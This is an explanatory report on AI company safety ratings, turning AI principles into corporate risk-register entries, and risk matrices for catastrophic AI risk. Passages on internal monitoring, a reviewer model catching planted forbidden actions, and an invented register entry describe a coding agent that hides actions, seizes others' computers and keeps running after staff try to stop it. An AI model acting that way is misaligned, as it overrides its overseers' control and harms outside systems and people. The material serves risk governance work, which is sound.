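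The institute gives existential safety a separate domain because, in its view, the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly call for companies to have a strategy on existential risk. Under the most demanding of the domain's four indicators, **Existential Safety Strategy**, a company should have a detailed, published plan that is very likely to keep AI under control once it matches or exceeds human ability. The company should also specify when it would halt development, how it would protect its systems from terrorists and hostile states, and how it would stop insiders from using superintelligence to seize political power. Documents that mainly advise other actors, such as governments, don't count.

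The institute found no explicit strategy of this kind at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, although all three had research agendas and partial commitments. Z.ai answered that it had an internal strategy but not a public one. The institute also looked for a numerical limit on the chance that control would fail, and found none at any of the nine companies.

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes Russell, one of the seven reviewers, asking for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. Russell says companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten, or even one in three. If the one-in-ten figure were also annual, it would be ten million times the level he asks for.

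**Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions** covers the AI systems a company uses internally, often before outsiders have access. Reviewers look for measures that would catch a model pursuing its own goals while appearing to obey, or for concrete plans to introduce such measures when models reach specific abilities. Research on monitoring doesn't count unless the company says how it uses or plans to use the results.

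OpenAI had some of the most concrete evidence here. It uses one of its most capable models to review its internal coding agents' actions and written reasoning, and to alert the company to actions that may break its rules or go against the user's intent. Anthropic had promised to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. The institute found no public plan at xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, though Z.ai described some internal monitoring in its survey response.

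**Technical AI Safety Research** is mostly a count of publications that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks. From 2023 to May 2026, Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta nine and Alibaba Cloud four. The other companies had none.

**Supporting External Safety Research** covers mentoring, funding and model access for outside researchers. A Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the grading sheets, companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in effect give researchers deep access. Publishing weights also makes it easier for anyone to retrain the model without its safeguards, which is a concern under one of the current-harms indicators. The same decision could therefore help a company's score in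 one domain and hurt it in another.

A company that wanted to adopt these indicators would have to add key control indicators, which measure whether a protective measure works well enough. The monitoring indicator comes closest to this, but it mainly records whether a company has a monitor or a plan for one. A key control indicator would be the share of deliberately planted bad actions that the monitor catches. Likewise, 46 papers are evidence of effort, but not that a company knows how to control its next model.

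### The results of July 2026

No company did better than C+ overall.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
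| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The institute's text disagrees with its table in two places. One is OpenAI's overall grade, which is C+ at the start of the results but C in the table. C appears to be correct, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for C+ and all the other overall grades are consistent with rounding down. Rounding to the nearest grade would also raise Anthropic to B− and xAI to D−.

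The text also states that no company exceeded C− in existential safety, and the Future of Life Institute repeats this on the Index's web page. The highest grade for that domain is D+ in both the main table and the separate domain table, so the statement is true but makes the best result sound slightly better than it was.

Six of the nine companies received an F for existential safety. The reviewers found that the other three also had "no explicit safety strategy", and graded them higher only for their research record and their support for outside researchers. A D+ rather than an F is therefore little evidence that a company has a plan. On the institute's scale, a D means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans, and an A requires "quantitative safeguards", which no company had.

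Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall score, the same as information sharing. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing therefore raises its overall grade, a C+, considerably. Anyone using the Index to judge preparation for extinction risks should rely on the existential-safety grade instead of the overall one.

### How reliable the grades are

Reviewers choose their own weights, which can change a grade a lot. In this invented example, the developer deserves a B for both research and support of outsiders, but an F for both strategy and monitoring. The table shows the domain grade each of three reviewers would give it, rounded down.

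| Reviewer's weights | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for each indicator | 1.5 | D+ |
| 70% for strategy, 10% for each of the others | 0.6 | F |
| 50% for research, 30% for outside support, 10% for each of the others | 2.4 | C+ |

The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping the grades consistent. It keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't publish how far the reviewers disagreed, so readers can't tell whether a small difference is meaningful. For example, Google DeepMind published more safety research than OpenAI but received a D, while OpenAI received a D+. That may reflect OpenAI's more concrete monitoring, or which reviewers graded the domain. The gap between the top three companies and the other six is more reliable, because all three are ahead of the other six in every domain. In current harms, safety frameworks and governance,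 however, the lowest grade among the top three is only one step above the highest among the other six.

Fixed weights would make the grades easier to reproduce. But if research output always counted for a quarter of the domain, a company could raise its grade by publishing more papers, even if its plan for controlling its models was weak. A reviewer with discretion can refuse to give credit for the extra papers. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the discretion and publish the range of grades in each domain.

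A more basic problem is that the evidence comes mainly from the companies. The institute writes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It couldn't assess spending on protecting model weights from theft because companies rarely disclose it. It also warns that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, which is harder to observe. An F may mean a company does nothing or publishes nothing, and a risk manager would respond to these quite differently.

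The survey fills some of the gaps, but only for companies that answer. It is also the closest thing in the Index to the companies' own account. Some answers were plainly unflattering. OpenAI, for instance, reported that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body if tests showed that a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk.

The grades also reflect the reviewers' views about which safety methods could work. Several companies put much of their effort into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One reviewer considered this inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Companies can reasonably dispute these judgements, because nobody has yet had to control a superintelligent system. Since the grades depend partly on such judgements, better documentation alone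 might not raise a company above a D.

The institute is also not a neutral grader, because it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, which most of the companies it grades are trying to build. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed the institute's Superintelligence Statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. At least four of the seven reviewers (Russell, Robert Trager, Sneha Revanur and Yi Zeng) signed the red-lines call, and a fifth, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 sentence on extinction. The institute selected the reviewers for expertise and an absence of conflicts of interest, but a panel with these views was unlikely to be lenient about existential safety.

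However, the two self-referential indicators don't seem to have had much influence. Z.ai received a D for information sharing even though its chief executive signed the statement and the company answered the survey. Anthropic got a B+ although none of its leaders had signed. The institute also publishes its grading sheets, so a company can challenge any item of evidence. Some of the most important findings don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI risk. For example, a company that has published a numerical limit on the chance of losing control can point to that limit.

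The grades have no legal force, so they affect companies mainly through publicity. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP news agency report, led with Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure to combat "existential" threats. A company with a bad grade can lose customers or recruits, a kind of loss that corporate risk registers already record. The Index gives a company a commercial reason to care about harm outside the company, but only as far as the people it depends on read the grades.

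The institute's recommendations to individual companies are easier to act on than the grades. For example, it recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative risk thresholds with quantitative ones, that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely, and that DeepSeek publish a safety framework. It also wants several companies to restore their weakened commitments to pause development and to clarify who can stop a release. Unlike most of the Asilomar principles, these recommendations specify who should act, and an outsider could check whether they had. The institute presents them as ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some, such as publishing a policy that already exists, may take little effort because they would hardly change the company's actual risk.

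## From a principle to an entry in the register

Before a company can enter an Asilomar principle in its register, it usually has to specify who must act and what they must do. It also has to decide how much of a principle about humanity it is responsible for, and many companies never complete these steps.

### Why principles stall inside companies

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) mapped the ethical guidelines for AI that companies, research institutions and public bodies had issued over about five years. The guidelines converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (doing no harm), responsibility, and privacy. But they differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. A risk manager needs most of this information to write a register entry.

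In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that AI development lacks four things that support ethical principles in medicine: common aims and duties to the client, a professional history and norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. Doctors must put the patient's interests first, and their profession can punish them if they don't, but AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. A risk register can help with the missing methods and provides some accountability inside the company, but it doesn't create a duty to anyone outside.

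The most direct evidence on risk management comes from McGrath, Hevner and de Vreede (2024), in *Managing Ethical Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Business Applications*. They surveyed people at US organisations through an online panel. From the 2,047 people who responded to a screening round, they selected those with some responsibility for AI at organisations that were developing AI and had at least 100 staff. They invited 277 of them to the main survey and received 206 valid responses.

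About 70% of respondents reported that their organisation had written down ethical principles for AI, and 57% that it trained staff in them, but only 42% that it monitored and enforced them. Only 62 of the 206 respondents (30%) reported that their organisation monitored and enforced practices, the working rules that put a principle into effect. When asked how their organisation managed AI risk, 150 respondents chose its technology processes and only 75 chose enterprise risk management, though they could choose more than one answer. At many of these organisations, AI risks may therefore never reach the register that the board sees.

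McGrath and colleagues identify four gaps:

- Ethical principles don't translate well into practices.
- Companies assess AI systems at fixed intervals, although the systems and their surroundings keep changing.
- Enterprise risk management concentrates on economic risks and neglects ethical ones.
- When a company does find an ethical risk, it has no remedy ready.

The survey is good evidence for the first gap but less direct evidence for the others. It didn't examine the contents of any organisation's register. The group infers the third gap partly from the usual risk categories in the literature, and partly from respondents' hopes that AI would improve things like reputation and customer trust. Each response is also one employee's account of a whole organisation, and the sample isn't representative of US organisations of that size. The principles dealt with matters such as justice and autonomy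 rather than extinction, but companies would probably find extinction no easier to deal with.

The difficulty has persisted since these studies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work in industry, reports meaningful progress and persistent challenges. According to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, developers now try to put ethics into practice through risk management, with tools such as incident logs and review boards, but the gap remains.

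McGrath and colleagues use autonomy to show where people get stuck when applying a principle. Designers can't apply it until someone has decided which decisions people should keep and when they should take back those they have delegated. It is often unclear whose job it is to make these choices.

### Four questions to ask of a principle

No single standard contains the procedure below, though most of its parts have precedents. It starts with four questions:

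1. **Who must act?** If the principle doesn't specify anyone, the company makes itself the subject and notes separately what only others can do.
2. **What does the company control?** This covers its own systems, staff, money and contracts, and usually not its rivals or its customers' defences.
3. **What could somebody observe?** An auditor needs a document, a payment, a test result or an incident to look at.
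4. **What would count as a breach?** If no conduct would break the rule, the company hasn't committed itself to anything.

The Asilomar Risks principle requires planning for AI risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact". It doesn't specify who must plan, so the invented $50 billion developer takes responsibility for the systems it builds and runs. It decides which models to train, which tools and accounts to give them, who watches them and when to switch them off. Expected impact is an estimate that nobody can observe, but an auditor can check whether the company made one, what it then spent and what its tests found.

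The question about breaches is the hardest because of the word "commensurate". If effort must be proportional to expected harm, the natural breach is putting less effort into a larger expected harm than into a smaller one. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, objected to this reading in an interview for *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017). He thought attention should be proportional to how useful it is likely to be, since people can't make much progress on some of the larger risks.

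That is a fair point, but a company could use it as an excuse to do nothing about its worst risk. The developer can allow for it by requiring a written reason for doing nothing. If the reason is that no measure would help, the company can still avoid the risk by not building or running the system.

The developer ends up with a rule about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Before staff give an agent new access, they must estimate the harm it could do to outsiders. When the expected harm is larger, they must put in more effort or explain in writing why more effort wouldn't help. An auditor could catch the company breaking this rule. The rule is much narrower than the principle, which covers every AI risk.

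### Cause, event and consequence

The next step is to write down what could go wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six risks and calls the cause of each one a "hazard". Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if the harm would be widespread and significant, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

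| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model that can help make them | Someone releases a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | A model that can attack computers | A cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
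| Gradual loss of control | AI with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | Unstable relations between countries | Almost anything | International conflict and war |

These rows have the right form but are too general for a register. An engineer can't inspect "a superintelligent AI" today. Chin also observes that arguments for a sudden loss of control usually leave out the physical steps, and takes the steps in the table from a fictional scenario.

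The developer therefore has to replace the hazard with something it already runs. Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a good starting point to Conn in 2017. She considered unwanted, surprising behaviour by AI agents an immediate risk because people are bad at specifying the agents' objectives and constraints.

Ziosi and colleagues describe several methods that safety engineers use to fill in the rest. In a fishbone analysis, staff draw a fish, write the outcome at its head and work backwards, adding the causes as bones. This suits principles that start from an outcome, such as a catastrophe. In a hazard and operability study, they review a process using guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". For the developer's agents, they might ask what happens if *no* person reads the log before an agent acts, or if the agent has *more* accounts than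 its task needs.

Ziosi and colleagues also find that many frontier developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and cover its access and surroundings less systematically. The developer should record both, because it can withdraw an agent's password in minutes but may have to retrain a model to change what it can do.

A scenario can be too broad or too narrow. "We lose control of AI" is too broad to test. "An agent deletes one of our databases" is easy to test, but it would harm only the company, so it has little to do with the principle. Making the scenario too narrow is the more tempting mistake, because it produces a tidy entry with measures that work. The developer settles on a scenario in which an agent that staff use for coding takes over other people's computers.

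### The completed entry

Everything in this entry is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and source | 31; Asilomar Risks principle |
| Cause | Coding agents work for days with access to company servers and the internet; their instructions don't cover every case, and staff read only a sample of the logs |
| Event | An agent acts outside its instructions, takes over computers that belong to others and keeps running after staff try to stop it |
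| Outside harm | Hospitals, banks and utilities lose their systems, with at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage |
| Worst outside harm | People never regain control of the agent or its copies, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects |
| Company loss | Lawsuits, fines, lost customers and possibly closure; at most $50 billion |
| Likelihood and scores | Not yet estimated |
| Risk owner | Daniel Osei, head of research computing |
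| Measures | A second model reviews each action; agents run on a separate network; from June, a person must approve every new outside connection |
| Key risk indicator | Forbidden actions that agents attempt each week |
| Key control indicator | Share of planted forbidden actions that the reviewing model catches |
| Evidence | It caught 46 of 50 in the last test; nobody has tested it on an agent that tries to hide its actions |
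| Scope and assumptions | Covers agents that staff use, not those that customers use; assumes that an agent can't alter its own logs |
| Breach | An agent gets new access before staff have estimated the harm it could do |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or before a more capable model goes into internal use |

Harm outside the company and loss to the company have separate fields because a single total would hide which of them a measure reduces. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, campaigners and academics, also separates the two. Its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (July 2026) distinguishes "impacts" on people, society and the environment from "risks" to a company's cash flow and access to finance. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, bases its process on ISO 31000 but considers only harm to humans, society and the environment, then feeds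 the results into enterprise risk management.

The Partnership on AI draft also gives companies a useful way to describe outside harm before quantifying it, by considering how many people it affects, how grave it is, and whether those people can be restored to their earlier state. The worst case in entry 31 is as bad as possible on all three counts. It has its own row because the same event could also end after a week of disruption, and a single average would misrepresent both outcomes.

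The score of 46 out of 50 in the evidence row is limited evidence because it comes from actions that staff planted, and an agent that wanted to avoid detection might behave differently. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many protective measures for frontier AI are recent and lack a track record in real use. They also recommend that a register document its scope and assumptions, how staff found each risk, and every change to the entry. With the assumptions recorded, a reviewer can see at once that entry 31 no longer holds if the agents later gain the ability to alter their logs.

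### What the same principle yields for a bank

A hypothetical bank with 6 million customers buys all its AI from vendors, so it controls far less than the developer does. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI risk at the world's largest companies, compares a hospital that uses a vision model to diagnose skin cancer with a retailer that uses the same model to process returned goods. The hospital might harm patients if the model is less accurate on darker skin, while fraudsters might trick the retailer's system. Both organizations control how they use the model but not how the developer trained it, so their responsibility differs from the developer's.

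For the bank, the Risks principle might produce this entry, which is also invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | A purchased agent screens payments for fraud at this bank and many others, and the vendor can update it overnight |
| Event | After an update, the agent blocks legitimate payments at several banks at once |
| Outside harm | Millions of people don't receive wages or can't pay rent for several days |
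| Company loss | Compensation, fines and lost customers |
| Risk owner | Ruth Adler, head of payments |
| Measures | The contract requires ten days' notice of updates; staff test each update on past payments; the old screening system stays ready |
| Evidence | In the last drill, staff switched to the old system in 50 minutes |

The harm here comes from many institutions relying on similar systems. Chin gives an example of automated systems making a problem worse together. In May 2010, a large sell order and the reactions of high-speed trading programs wiped almost $1 trillion off US share values. The fall and rebound took less than half an hour.

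The bank doesn't need its own version of entry 31 unless it gives agents similar access. It can't test whether the vendor could lose control of a model, but it can ask for the vendor's safety framework, write conditions into the contract and take its business elsewhere. Under the Partnership on AI draft, companies consider which risks they can mitigate, which need action by vendors, customers or governments, and how much leverage they have over them. One bank probably has little leverage over a frontier developer, so Soares's point about usefulness applies. The bank should put most of its effort into its own payments, even if the vendor's failure could do far more harm.

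### A principle no company can fulfil alone

The Race Avoidance principle, on cooperation between AI teams, is harder to turn into a register entry. A developer controls its own tests and release dates and can offer to cooperate, but it can't make other teams accept. The principle also fits badly into the cause, event and consequence form. In the geopolitical row of Chin's table, for example, almost anything could be the event. Fishbone analysis doesn't help much either. Ziosi and colleagues report that Koessler and Schuett (2023) consider it unsuitable for risks such as competitive dynamics, in which causes interact instead of forming a simple chain.

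One of the developer's three options is **an entry on its own conduct**. The cause is a rival's announcement of a new model, the event is that managers shorten the safety tests to keep up, and the consequence is that a dangerous flaw reaches the public. The developer could set a minimum testing period that only the board can waive, and compare planned with actual days of testing. These measures are entirely within its control, but they don't slow anyone else down, and the board will feel pressure to grant a waiver each time a rival gets ahead.

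A principle can also become **a commitment to joint action**, with an owner and a date. For example, the head of policy might have to propose a shared set of minimum tests to four named rivals by 30 June. The company could add a promise to delay a release if the others do the same, once its lawyers have checked this against competition law. An auditor can verify that the proposal was sent, but the owner can meet the commitment even if no rival agrees.

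The last is **a recorded gap**. The company records in the register what the principle requires, why it can't do this alone, who could, and what would make it look at the gap again, such as a new law or a rival's offer. Writing the entry takes ten minutes and changes nothing by itself, but directors can then see that the company has endorsed a principle it isn't fulfilling. Without an owner and a review date, the gap will become permanent.

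A company can combine all three, but it should always write the entry on its own conduct. Without that entry, it can treat a failed proposal or a well-documented gap as permission to race.

### Checking the register against 24 risks

A register built from principles has gaps, because the principles reflect their writers' interests and blind spots. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that its researchers keep updating, offers an independent check. It sorts AI risks into 24 types drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. For each type, a risk manager records the number of the matching register entry, notes a gap, or explains why the type doesn't apply.

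The names and shortened definitions below follow Saeri and colleagues. The last column is a judgement about the invented developer. "Entry" means the developer can do much to reduce the risk from its own systems. "Own part" means the outcome depends mainly on many actors, so the register needs an entry on the developer's contribution and a recorded gap for the rest.

| Risk | In short | Developer |
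|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | AI treats people unequally because of traits such as race or gender | Entry |
| Toxic content | AI exposes users to abusive, unsafe or illegal material | Entry |
| Unequal performance | AI works less well for some groups | Entry |
| Loss of privacy | AI leaks or infers personal information | Entry |
| AI security vulnerabilities | Attackers exploit weaknesses in AI systems | Entry |
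| False information | AI spreads errors by accident | Entry |
| Loss of consensus reality | Personalised falsehoods erode what people believe in common | Own part |
| Disinformation and influence | People use AI for propaganda, censorship or surveillance | Entry |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People use AI to build weapons or attack computers | Entry |
| Fraud and scams | People use AI to cheat, blackmail or impersonate others | Entry |
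| Overreliance and unsafe use | Users trust or depend on AI too much | Entry |
| Loss of human agency | People hand over key decisions and lose control of their lives | Own part |
| Power centralisation | Those who control powerful AI gain too much power | Own part |
| Inequality and unemployment | AI removes jobs or makes them worse | Own part |
| Devaluation of human creativity | AI output undermines creative and intellectual work | Own part |
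| Competitive dynamics | A race leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | Own part |
| Governance failure | Rules and oversight fall behind the technology | Own part |
| Environmental harm | Data centres and hardware damage the environment | Own part |
| AI misalignment | AI acts against human goals or values | Entry |
| Dangerous capabilities | AI gains abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception | Entry |
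| Capability and robustness | AI fails or performs unreliably | Entry |
| Transparency and interpretability | People can't explain an AI system's decisions | Entry |
| AI welfare | People mistreat AI systems that may be sentient | Entry |
| Multi-agent risks | AI agents interact in harmful ways, such as collusion | Own part |

The check reveals at least two omissions in the developer's register. Entry 31 covers only a single agent going wrong, so no entry covers the company's agents colluding with each other or with another firm's agents. The register also has no entry on who inside the company could use its most capable model to gain power over others. That risk is easy to miss, and Saeri and colleagues found that none of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged it. The list also includes environmental harm and users' emotional dependence on AI, which no Asilomar principle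 mentions.

The 24 types are headings, so a company that only copies them into its register hasn't identified any specific risks. They also overlap, since a misaligned system may use dangerous capabilities. Extinction isn't a separate type because several of the types could lead to it, so each entry needs its own worst-case row. Koessler and Schuett also warn that such lists can give a misleading sense of completeness.

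### Partnership on AI's draft framework

Rather than build all this from scratch, a company can start from the Corporate AI Risk Assessment Framework, a draft that Partnership on AI published in May 2026. The framework grew out of a recommendation in *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), the organization's study of 50 large companies' reports. The draft is still open for public feedback, according to Partnership on AI's *Enterprise AI* page.

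Partnership on AI's *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management* contrasts the draft with the ISO and NIST documents, which set out a process for managing risk. The draft identifies the issues a company should put through that process. It applies to the whole company rather than a single AI system, and it also covers suppliers and customers. It is intended for boards, senior executives and staff in areas such as risk, strategy and compliance. Investors can also use it to find questions to ask companies.

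This makes it a good model for the bank, whose AI risks are spread across lending, payments, hiring and a dozen vendors. The frontier developer will need to add more, because the examples in the announcement include leaks of company data, AI in recruitment, and AI that finds security flaws in operating systems, but not loss of control. The case for using the draft is also largely commercial, because early movers can limit their liability and gain trust. The programme's steering committee includes people from Google, Microsoft, Adobe and TikTok, who should help keep the framework practical, but their involvement also means that companies help choose the questions they will have to answer.

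### Whether existential risk belongs in a company's register

A director who reads entry 31 might object that human extinction is a matter for states. One reason is Chin's conclusion that many of the six risks lie outside model developers' control. When AI gradually displaces human labour, for instance, the harm comes from abilities that customers want. Most of the work then falls to whoever manages AI's spread through society and makes sure that people can still meet their needs. A developer that held back alone would also leave the market to its rivals.

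Legitimacy is also a problem, because everyone bears the risk of extinction but nobody elected the developer's managers to decide how much of it is acceptable. A register may be the wrong tool too. Scoring extinction by the company's loss understates it, while scoring it by everyone's loss could rank it above every other entry, however unlikely it is. A government might see an entry with an owner and a list of measures and conclude that the company has the risk under control.

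States can't manage AI risks without the companies that build the systems. Saeri and colleagues point out that governments can enforce regulation, but the work it requires happens inside the company, because only the company can identify, assess and manage the risks of its own systems. A government that wanted to limit the developer's internal agents would first have to ask the developer what they can reach. In a Delphi study by some of the same researchers, 272 experts assigned the most responsibility for AI risks to both developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies, so they evidently didn't think one group's responsibility relieved the other of its own.

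Timing also supports the reply. For a sudden loss of control, Chin places the measures mainly before the event, such as halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. A state could order the halt, but the developer would probably see the warning signs first. Chin considers a focus on developers necessary but not sufficient.

The idea that developers should manage such risks isn't new, either. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote guidance for developers and others on events with catastrophic consequences for society. It was meant for use with NIST's AI framework, then still in preparation. Nuclear regulators and operators already divide the job in much this way. In Britain, a regulator sets the level of risk above which a plant is unacceptable, and the operator has to show that its plant stays below it.

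The objection is therefore right about who should set the limit, but it is a poor reason to leave the register blank. No employee could own "human extinction" as an entry, so it is better recorded as the worst outcome of an entry such as "Our agent takes over other people's computers." The weakness in this reply is that the people who know most about the agents work for the company, which may have to delay a product if their estimate of the risk is high.

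## Estimating likelihood and severity for catastrophic AI risks

Entry 31 in the hypothetical developer's risk register covers an agent that takes over other people's computers. The entry still has no likelihood or score. Companies often fill in these fields with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. The method is quick, but it tends to rank rare catastrophes too low.

### How a matrix ranks two risks

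In the common five-by-five version, staff sort each risk into one of five likelihood bands and one of five impact bands. They multiply the two band numbers to get a score from 1 to 25, and usually colour the grid from green (low) to red (high). The developer's bands are invented, like all its other figures in this section:

| Band | Chance in a year | Company loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% or less | Less than $1 million |
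| 2 | More than 1% but less than 10% | $1 million to $5 million |
| 3 | 10% to 30% | $5 million to $50 million |
| 4 | 30% to 70% | $50 million to $500 million |
| 5 | More than 70% | More than $500 million |

Suppose the agent in entry 31 has a 0.1% chance each year of spreading far enough to do $1 trillion of harm outside the developer. The developer is worth $50 billion, so it can lose at most that much. Suppose there is also a 50% chance of a small data leak that would cost the developer $10 million.

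| | Catastrophe | Data leak |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix score | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Expected company loss | 0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million a year | 50% × $10 million = $5 million a year |
| Expected outside harm | 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year | Not estimated |

The leak scores more than twice as high as the catastrophe, even though the company's expected loss from the catastrophe is ten times as large. A company that addresses its highest-scoring risks first would address the leak before the catastrophe.

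The wide bands are part of the problem. The top impact band has no upper limit, so a loss of $600 million and the loss of the whole company both score 5. The large data leak in entry 14, with a 10% chance and a $400 million cost, also scores 12 (3 × 4), although its exposure is eight times that of the small leak.

The multiplication causes trouble too, because band numbers are only ranks. Suppose each band stood for ten times as much as the band below it. A risk in likelihood band 1 and impact band 5 would then have the same expected loss as a risk in band 3 for both, since it would be 100 times less likely and 100 times more costly. But their scores would be 5 and 9. (Adding the band numbers would give both risks a 6, which is correct.)

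### Cox's criticism

In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed the method mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. It can also give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. When the more severe risks are less frequent, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that managers would do better to rank the risks at random.

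A two-by-two matrix can rate smaller risks above larger ones. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk that is high on one scale is "medium", and a risk that is high on neither is "low". Suppose also that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, so that worse events are rarer. An event with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 is a medium risk, and the product of the two is 0.065. An event with 0.375 on both scales is a low risk, but its product is 0.14, more than twice as large. In this example, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one.

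Cox also worked out how a company would have to colour a matrix to make it consistent. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the proof, lists three conditions:

- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A small increase in likelihood and impact never moves a risk straight from green to red.
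- Equal risks get equal colours, as far as a grid allows.

Every cell in the lowest likelihood band must therefore be green, however severe the impact, because the band starts at zero and each of its cells includes events with almost no chance of happening. The proof assumes that impact has a maximum. If there is no practical maximum, as with AI catastrophes, the same cell can contain both a negligible risk and the largest risk in the register, and no colour suits both. The developer could instead colour the whole top impact band red, but then a catastrophe with a one-in-a-trillion chance would look as urgent as a likely one.

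The fault is less common in practice than the theory might suggest. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for it in data on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The worse infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. Risks in the green cells differed by a factor of 1,000, but every yellow risk was larger than every green one. The researchers got a wrong ranking only after adding data points generated from a curve they had fitted to the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform organisations' decisions but not drive them.

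That seems right for ordinary risks. But health agencies could estimate the frequencies of the 12 infections from records, and none was nearly as severe as an AI catastrophe. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing bands with numerical ranges and probability distributions. The developer could reasonably keep its matrix for leaks and stolen laptops, and estimate its few catastrophic risks separately.

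### What limited liability does to the company's estimate

The developer's owners can lose at most $50 billion, because people harmed by a limited company can't normally claim its shareholders' houses or savings. Once the developer is bankrupt, further harm costs its owners nothing. If it caused $1 trillion of damage, they would bear only 5%.

Whether a company counts harm to outsiders or only its own losses affects which safety measures look worthwhile. Suppose a measure costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of the catastrophe, from 0.1% to 0.05%. It reduces expected outside harm by $500 million a year, two and a half times its cost. But it reduces the company's expected loss by only $25 million a year, so a manager who counts only company loss would reject it.

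Even $50 billion is a high estimate of the company's loss, because it assumes that the catastrophe wipes out the company's entire value. The company might lose less if, for example, criminals had misused the model and the courts put most of the blame on them.

### How far the answer depends on the probability

Nobody has a record of such catastrophes from which to calculate the 0.1%. This table shows what happens if the true figure is higher or lower:

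| Chance in a year | Expected outside harm | Expected company loss | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $10 million | $500,000 | 5 |
| 0.01% | $100 million | $5 million | 5 |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $50 million | 5 |
| 1% | $10 billion | $500 million | 5 |

The risk grows a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom, but the score stays the same.

When risks are ranked by the company's losses, the catastrophe outranks the small leak only if its probability is above 0.01%, and people find it very hard to distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%. Ranking by harm outside the company depends much less on that estimate, and the catastrophe comes first in all four rows unless the leak would cost customers at least $20 million. The developer therefore doesn't need a precise probability to know that the catastrophe deserves attention, though it would need a more precise one to decide how much to spend.

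### When the outcome is extinction

Neither kind of loss gives a useful score for extinction. At a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, the company's expected loss is still $50 million a year, the same as for a 0.1% annual chance of $1 trillion in damage.

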